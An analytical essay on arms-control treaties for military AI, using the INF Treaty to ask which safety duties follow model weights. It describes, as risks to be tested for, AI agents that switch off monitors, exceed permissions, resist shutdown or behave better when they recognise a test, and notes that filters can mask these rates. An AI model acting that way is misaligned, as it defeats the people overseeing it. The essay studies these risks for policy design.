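The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25. The treaty was in force until 2019.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the two missiles as "externally identical". Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes only the first stages as alike, which fits the treaty better. Article VI allowed each side to make a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile. It did not allow a second such stage.

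Inspectors still had to check that a canister marked as an SS-25 did not contain an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the two missiles produced different patterns of neutrons outside the canister. Inspectors measured these patterns with radiation detectors and could identify the missile without opening the warhead or learning its design.

C and G resemble these missiles in that both contain the same base weights *W*. But the INF rule depended on stages that were not interchangeable, and weights are. Anyone who has C's weights, *W* + *c*, and a file of the differences between the versions, *g* − *c*, can add them together:

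(*W* + *c*) + (*g* − *c*) = *W* + *g*.

The result is G. An inspector could approve C in the morning, and an engineer could turn it into G before lunch.

Inspectors with access to the file could detect the change by computing the file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one weight does, and comparing it with the hash of the version they approved. This check is reliable and takes little computation, but it shows only that somebody has altered the file, not whether the alteration is harmless. It also doesn't show whether the approved file is the one running or whether another copy exists elsewhere.

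Finding out what an alteration does to a model requires testing its behaviour, which is much less dependable than counting a warhead's neutrons. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, while a warhead emits the same neutrons whether or not anyone is measuring them. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, conclude that AI has nothing comparable to the physical measurements behind nuclear agreements. They note that attempts to infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings are not yet conclusive enough for experts to generally accept them.

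Help Net Security suggests starting with computing power, which can be measured. Measuring it could help inspectors find a large military training run, but would probably miss the short run that turns C into G.

How serious this is depends on the treaty. INF inspectors needed their detectors because one missile was legal and the other was not. Under a weights rule, C and G have the same duties, so an inspector who finds a copy does not need to work out which version it is. Under a context rule, the inspector has to find out who is using the copy and for what, and cannot learn this from the weights. A split rule creates the problem only for the duties it relaxes. For example, if G may run without a biological weapons filter and C may not, inspectors need a way to catch a company that removes the filter from a civilian service and calls the model G.

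## Which duties could stay with the weights, and who would carry them out?

Under a split rule, drafters would have to decide which of a treaty's duties a ministry may relax. A duty can easily stay with the weights if it addresses a risk that is much the same wherever a copy runs, and if the ministry can carry it out without revealing much about its work. Few duties fully meet both conditions.

### Testing and guarding the weights

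Testing the base model is the easiest case. The company looks for dangerous abilities, such as skill at designing pathogens, and for bad tendencies that formed in the first round of training. Both exist before the company makes C or G, so the ministry's plans cannot change them. The company runs the tests on its own premises, on a model it also sells to the public, and the ministry reveals nothing. The only complication is that companies can branch off a government version at different points, so the tests should cover whichever model G came from.

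Securing the weights guards against theft. The chance of theft depends on the holder's building, network and staff, but a thief could do the same things with the file wherever it was stolen. The duty to secure the weights can therefore follow them to each new holder, who can meet it in their own way. A ministry could use its existing rules for secret files.

American law is moving in this direction. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* describes a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 that sets up a security framework for the Pentagon's AI, covering theft and tampering. According to Lawfare, another section has the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from hostile states. A ministry could confirm which standard it meets without revealing much, but having to show foreign inspectors where the copies are and how it guards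 them would reveal much more that a thief could use.

The duty to test each version for loss-of-control tendencies is harder to assign. The retraining that produces G may change how often the model evades monitoring, so C's results may not apply to G. The tendency is in the weights, but the damage depends on what the ministry connects G to. Drafters could therefore split the test in two. Every version would go through the same unclassified tasks, such as clearing space in a simulated file store while a monitor slows the work down, and that result would count under the treaty. The ministry would then run its own tests with its own tools and documents, and keep those results. It would not have to describe its missions to anyone, although rivals would still learn from a bad score on the standard tasks that it has a weak model.

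### Which refusals should survive?

A model's refusal to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons guards against misuse by a stranger, a rogue employee or a thief. The risk is lower on a classified network because vetting keeps out most strangers, but a single successful attempt could kill a great many people.

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention bind armed forces as well as civilians, so a defence ministry in a member state has no lawful reason to make these weapons. It does have lawful reasons to detect them, treat their victims and destroy old stocks, and a model that refuses the whole subject is useless for that work. Nuclear weapons are different because some governments hold them lawfully and employ people to maintain them.

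A treaty could require the weights to keep a narrow refusal, covering how to produce, improve or spread a biological or chemical weapon, and leave the other duties to the ministry. If a defence laboratory needed more for protective research, it could have a separate copy with very few users. This arrangement would reveal only a modest amount of secret information. Testers can check the refusal with a fixed set of forbidden questions, which they would have to keep secret. A laboratory that asked for an exception would reveal roughly what it studies.

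Most other refusals can depend on the context, because they guard against unknown users and the ministry knows who its users are. A duty to keep these refusals would also be unusually revealing, because a list of the requests that G accepts and C declines is close to a list of what the ministry wants to do. The exceptions are G's refusals to switch off its own monitoring or to copy its weights without permission, which belong with the control test.

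### Duties while the model is running

Monitoring can catch both a dishonest analyst and an agent that exceeds its permissions. How much monitoring a copy needs depends on its work, and the risk to secrecy depends almost entirely on who reads the logs. Prompts on a classified network may contain the names of informants, so no ministry would send them to a supplier, let alone to an international body. A ministry can read its own logs without revealing anything. The treaty could require that any copy working as an agent has a monitor it cannot switch off and that somebody reads the alerts. The ministry could decide the details. Claude Gov's monitor would satisfy that duty only if somebody looks at its risk scores.

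An incident report warns people who hold related copies. It may take weeks to find out whether a fault lies in the weights or in the ministry's set-up, so the ministry should not be able to withhold a report by deciding early that the cause was local. A full report could expose an operation or an unrepaired weakness. But the company could start checking C knowing only that a version of its base model had switched off a monitor during a long task with network access. The ministry could keep the target and the date to itself.

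Congress is considering domestic systems that could supply such reports. The House Armed Services Committee has a draft section on a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DOD* (Brown) calls the programme the first of its kind. A Senate committee wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). In July it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass. A treaty would have to add the step of sending a shortened report abroad.

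The remaining duty is to withdraw or correct a model once somebody has found a serious fault. Every identical copy has the fault, but the best response depends on how the copy is used. The company can take C offline in an hour, though this will annoy its customers. If the ministry switches off G during an operation, it may put soldiers in danger, so it might do better to cut G's network access at once and replace the model later. The duty to act can stay with the weights, with the ministry choosing what to do about G. The ministry would not want to announce that G is offline, because a rival would learn of a gap in the ministry's abilities, but it could confirm the withdrawal once a replacement is running.

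| Duty | Main risk | Does the risk change with context? | Cost in secrecy | Place in a split rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the base model | Dangerous abilities and inherited tendencies | No | None or almost none | Follows the weights |
| Secure the weights | Theft, then misuse | The chance of theft does; the harm afterwards does not | Low, unless foreigners inspect the site | Follows the weights; holder chooses the means |
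| Test each version for control | Loss of control | The tendency is in the weights; the damage depends on context | Moderate | Standard test follows the weights; ministry adds its own |
| Refuse help with mass-casualty weapons | Catastrophic misuse | Partly | Low to moderate | Narrow core follows the weights |
| Refuse other harmful requests | Ordinary misuse | Yes, almost entirely | High | Depends on context |
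| Monitor use | Misuse and loss of control | Yes | Very high if outsiders see prompts; low if the ministry reads them | Basic duty for agents; details depend on context |
| Report incidents | The same fault in related copies | Partly, and the cause may be unclear at first | High for a full report; moderate for a short one | Short report follows the weights |
| Withdraw or correct a faulty model | Continued use of a known fault | Urgency does; the fault does not | Moderate | Duty to act follows the weights; choice of action depends on context |

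### What the supplier can do after delivery

The company can perform the first duty before the ministry is involved. If it does the retraining itself, it can also run the standard control test on G before handing it over. After the handover, it may have very little control over the model. Anthropic, for example, cannot change or switch off a Claude model on the Pentagon's systems, or see the prompts. According to the August 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it neither performs nor supervises the Pentagon's tests, and only responds to feedback and requests.

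A supplier in that position can still guard its own copy, keep testing C, warn the department about a fault and train a replacement. It cannot monitor or withdraw G, and it will hear about an incident only if the department reports one.

OpenAI described a stronger position in February and March, since it runs the classifiers and could in principle tighten a filter after finding a fault. It also wrote that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. That might deter a breach, but ending the contract would be a clumsy way to withdraw a faulty model from a customer that had kept to the terms.

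Removing a model can be slow for a government too. On 5 March the Department of War gave its components 180 days to take Anthropic's products off their systems. The Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency, had announced an immediate block on Claude on 27 February. Neither was responding to a dangerous fault, and the department might move much faster if it had to. But a model that other software depends on takes longer to remove than one that staff use like a website, where access can be cut off in minutes. A ministry that has built G into its planning tools would need a tested way to work without it.

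After G leaves the company, a contractor might retrain it and another firm might host it. A bill before the U.S. Congress defines a "covered contract" to include training, fine-tuning, evaluation and hosting as well as supplying a model. A treaty would need to be similarly broad, or a ministry could escape the control test by having someone else retrain the model.

### A ban on suppliers' "kill switches"

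On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It requires those agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits. They can make exceptions for up to a year.

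The sentence is ambiguous about whether a supplier could keep a way to disable a system if disabling it required the government's approval. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* is more flexible, ruling out only disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". On either reading, a supplier may not withdraw a faulty model on its own initiative. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sums up the demand as no "kill switches".

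A treaty could not sensibly order the company to withdraw G from the Pentagon. A company like Anthropic has no technical means of doing so, and keeping such means would conflict with its customer's policy. The duty has to fall on the state, which controls the network, commands the people using G and signed the treaty. A workable clause might require each state to be able to stop any copy that its forces hold, and to stop, restrict or replace it within a set time after somebody confirms a serious fault. The company would describe the fault and help fix it. NSPM-11 would not prevent this, because it restrains companies and adversaries, not the government itself.

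It may, however, complicate OpenAI's arrangement. If OpenAI updates a classifier to block more requests, the department could argue that the company has degraded or materially modified the system. The contract could approve such updates in advance, but the published passages contain no such approval.

### Where NSPM-11 and a safety treaty want the same things

The White House also requires these AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary, which is nearly the opposite of loss of control. In Nguyen's reading, agencies must test a system before they deploy it, monitor it while it runs and be able to cut it off "the moment it goes wrong". A treaty's duties to test, monitor and withdraw would be much the same.

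NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days to produce baseline security practices and standard test methods. It also orders research into controllability and calls for the rules for national security systems to match the civilian ones where appropriate. A government with that policy could hardly argue that testing and control are incompatible with military use, though it could still object to foreign inspectors or to sharing results.

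The two sets of aims also differ in other ways. NSPM-11 defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards a given set of objectives. That describes obedience, but a very obedient model can still be hard for its owner to control if it obeys the wrong person, as Anthropic found with its own loosened model. The definition of incident response covers degraded performance and lost data, but it might miss an agent that exceeds its permissions to complete its task successfully. The public text does not use the term "incident response" again after defining it, though a classified annex may.

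The more basic difference is that NSPM-11 creates no obligations to anyone else. A later president could replace it, as Trump replaced Biden's version, and under its own terms it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If G breaks into a hospital network in another country, that country cannot rely on the memorandum.

### C and G under the three rules

Suppose a treaty allows a model to try to disable its monitor or exceed its permissions in at most 2% of runs on a control test. C does so in 1% of runs and G, which the company has retrained, in 3%. These numbers are invented.

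Under a weights rule, C passes and G fails, so the ministry may not use G until somebody fixes it. If the company retrains G and gets the rate down to 1.5%, G passes the control test, but it must still meet every other duty, including any duty to refuse what C refuses. If it can't, the ministry still has no lawful version.

Under a context rule with a defence carve-out, the treaty does not require a test of G. The ministry may run the same test, find the same 3% and decide to fix the model, or it may decide that 3% is acceptable because a person approves each important action. Other states would not learn the result or the ministry's reasoning.

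Under a split rule, the control test stays with the weights, so G fails at 3%, as it does under the weights rule. Once the repair brings G down to 1.5%, the split rule, unlike the weights rule, lets the ministry use G with its looser refusals, provided that G keeps the narrow refusal on mass-casualty weapons.

The number of runs can decide the outcome. With 200 runs of each model, testers would expect about two failures from C and six from G. Six failures are consistent with a true rate of about 1.4% to 6.4% (the 95% range), so the ministry could argue that G might be under the limit. Two failures are consistent with about 0.3% to 3.6%, so the company could not prove that C was under it either. With 1,000 runs, the ranges shrink to about 0.5–1.8% for C and 2.1–4.3% for G, which would settle the dispute by putting C under the limit and G over it. A treaty that sets a limit therefore also has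 to specify the number of runs and which side must prove its case when the results are inconclusive.

Now suppose the company delivers C's weights as G, without the filters and without any retraining. The model's own rate is 1% in both places, so C's test result is enough for G to pass and nobody needs to repeat the test. Without the filters, more dangerous actions would get through, and the ministry would have to compensate with its own monitors, permissions and human approvals.

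| Rule | G retrained, 3% on the test | G identical to C but without filters, 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rule | Fails; needs repair and must also meet any refusal and filter duties | Passes the control test but breaches any duty to run filters |
| Context rule with a defence carve-out | Treaty requires no test; ministry may use G | Treaty requires no test; ministry may use G |
| Split rule | Fails; needs repair but may keep its looser refusals | Passes on C's result; ministry chooses its own safeguards |

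These outcomes depend on testing the models with their filters off. Suppose a different model misbehaved in 15% of runs without filters, but testers left the filters on. If the filters stopped nine attempts in ten, the measured rate would be 1.5% and the model would pass. If the company then gave the ministry the same weights without the filters, the true rate would be 15%, more than seven times the limit, but the model would still have its certificate.

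### What should trigger a new test?

Requiring a full test after every change would be simple, but companies change models often, and a ministry may want the newest one within weeks. A rule based on how much computing a change uses, as in the EU's guidelines on modified models, would miss short training runs with large effects.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) offers a better pattern. It requires a new senior review if a modified weapon differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or likely countermeasures. For smaller changes, it still requires checks, automated where feasible, that "critical safety features have not been degraded". A treaty could likewise require a short automated control test after any change to the weights, and a full test if the change is large or the short test gives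 a worrying result.

The directive also compares a modified weapon with the version that officials approved, not just the previous one. Suppose each update to C adds 0.3 percentage points to its 1% failure rate. No single update looks important, but after four the rate is 2.2%, above the limit. A comparison with the last fully tested version would show the whole increase.

Some triggers don't involve the weights. If the ministry gives G a new tool, connects it to another network or lets it act without approval, the standard test result is still valid but the ministry's own tests are out of date. If the ministry removes a filter, it needs to check its other safeguards. If the company finds a new fault in C, or researchers develop a test that detects something the old one missed, every related version needs retesting, even if it hasn't changed.

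A treaty could not adopt the directive as it stands. The Department of Defense exempts autonomous cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system from it, so it would cover neither G's attacks on foreign networks nor its intelligence work. NSPM-11 also ordered a rewrite of the directive within 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, and no replacement appears to be public.

The rules would have to provide for emergencies. Under the 2023 directive, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. NSPM-11's exceptions for suppliers are a better model in one respect, because each has a fixed duration and the head of the agency must report it to the White House within 30 days. An emergency exemption from the control test could likewise lapse after a month or two unless the ministry had completed the test.

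### Who decides which duties follow the weights?

The duties would be harder to sort in a negotiation than the table suggests. A ministry may want G to ignore a shutdown order from an enemy who has captured a control terminal. A crude control test would count that as resistance to shutdown, while the ministry would call it a safety feature. The test would have to distinguish between orders from authorised people and orders from anyone else, and a model that learned to question who was giving an order might one day treat its own operators as unauthorised.

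Governments would also have a reason to classify duties in their own favour. A state that wants fewer tests could describe an agent's tendency to exceed its permissions as boldness suited to military tasks, and therefore as a matter of context. Drafters can limit this by listing the duties in an annex and specifying that a disputed duty stays with the weights until the parties agree otherwise. Some defence ministries would be less willing to sign a treaty with that default.

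### Can a ministry mark its own work?

If the state carries out the duties after delivery, it will mostly be certifying itself. In the United States, the senior officials who approve autonomous weapons under the 2023 directive all work for the Pentagon. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) created a team to assess AI models and requires it to assess major systems by 2028, but the Pentagon's chief AI officer leads the team. The Senate committee wants to give testing duties to the Pentagon's operational test office, but according to Liang, this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

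In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new directive shortened testing or sped up fielding. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped oversee the policy on emerging weapons, generally approves of what NSPM-11 says about human responsibility. But he argues, in the article with Nguyen, that such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances.

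Self-certification is common in civilian AI too, and a company has a commercial reason to pass its own model. A ministry at least suffers directly if its model fails. Still, an outside check would help. Cleared testers from a civilian agency, or from an ally, could repeat some of the tests inside the ministry's own building. Suppose that they repeat one in five, chosen at random, and that a repeat always exposes a false result. A ministry that falsifies five results would escape detection with a probability of

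0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 33%.

It would therefore be more likely than not to get caught, and the testers would never need to take a prompt or file out of the building.

### Results that nobody outside can see

Even an honest test reassures other states only if they learn something about it. When reporters asked about reviews of autonomous weapons in 2023, the Pentagon said it could not comment on the process for any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). NSPM-11 provides for publishing the new test methods only "where appropriate" and does not provide for publishing results.

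Legislators can sometimes see what the public cannot. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* covers notification of waivers under the weapons directive, which should make it harder for officials to skip a review quietly. But in November the president ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately if Congress asks about their work for the executive branch. Contractors must withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of the order in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A supplier that knew of a bad test result might therefore be unable to give Congress its correspondence about that result.

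A treaty could require the ministry to disclose only which base model G came from, the date of G's last control test, and whether G passed. The ministry could also publish a hash of each sealed test report. If a dispute arose years later, it could open the report to agreed inspectors, who would recompute the hash to check that nobody had changed the report since. A matching hash would not show that the original report was true.

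Other states could test C themselves, which would give them some evidence. If C failed badly and the ministry reported that G, a lightly retrained version of it, had passed easily, they would have good reason to ask for an explanation. If C passed and the ministry reported that G had passed too, they could not tell from C's results whether the report was true.
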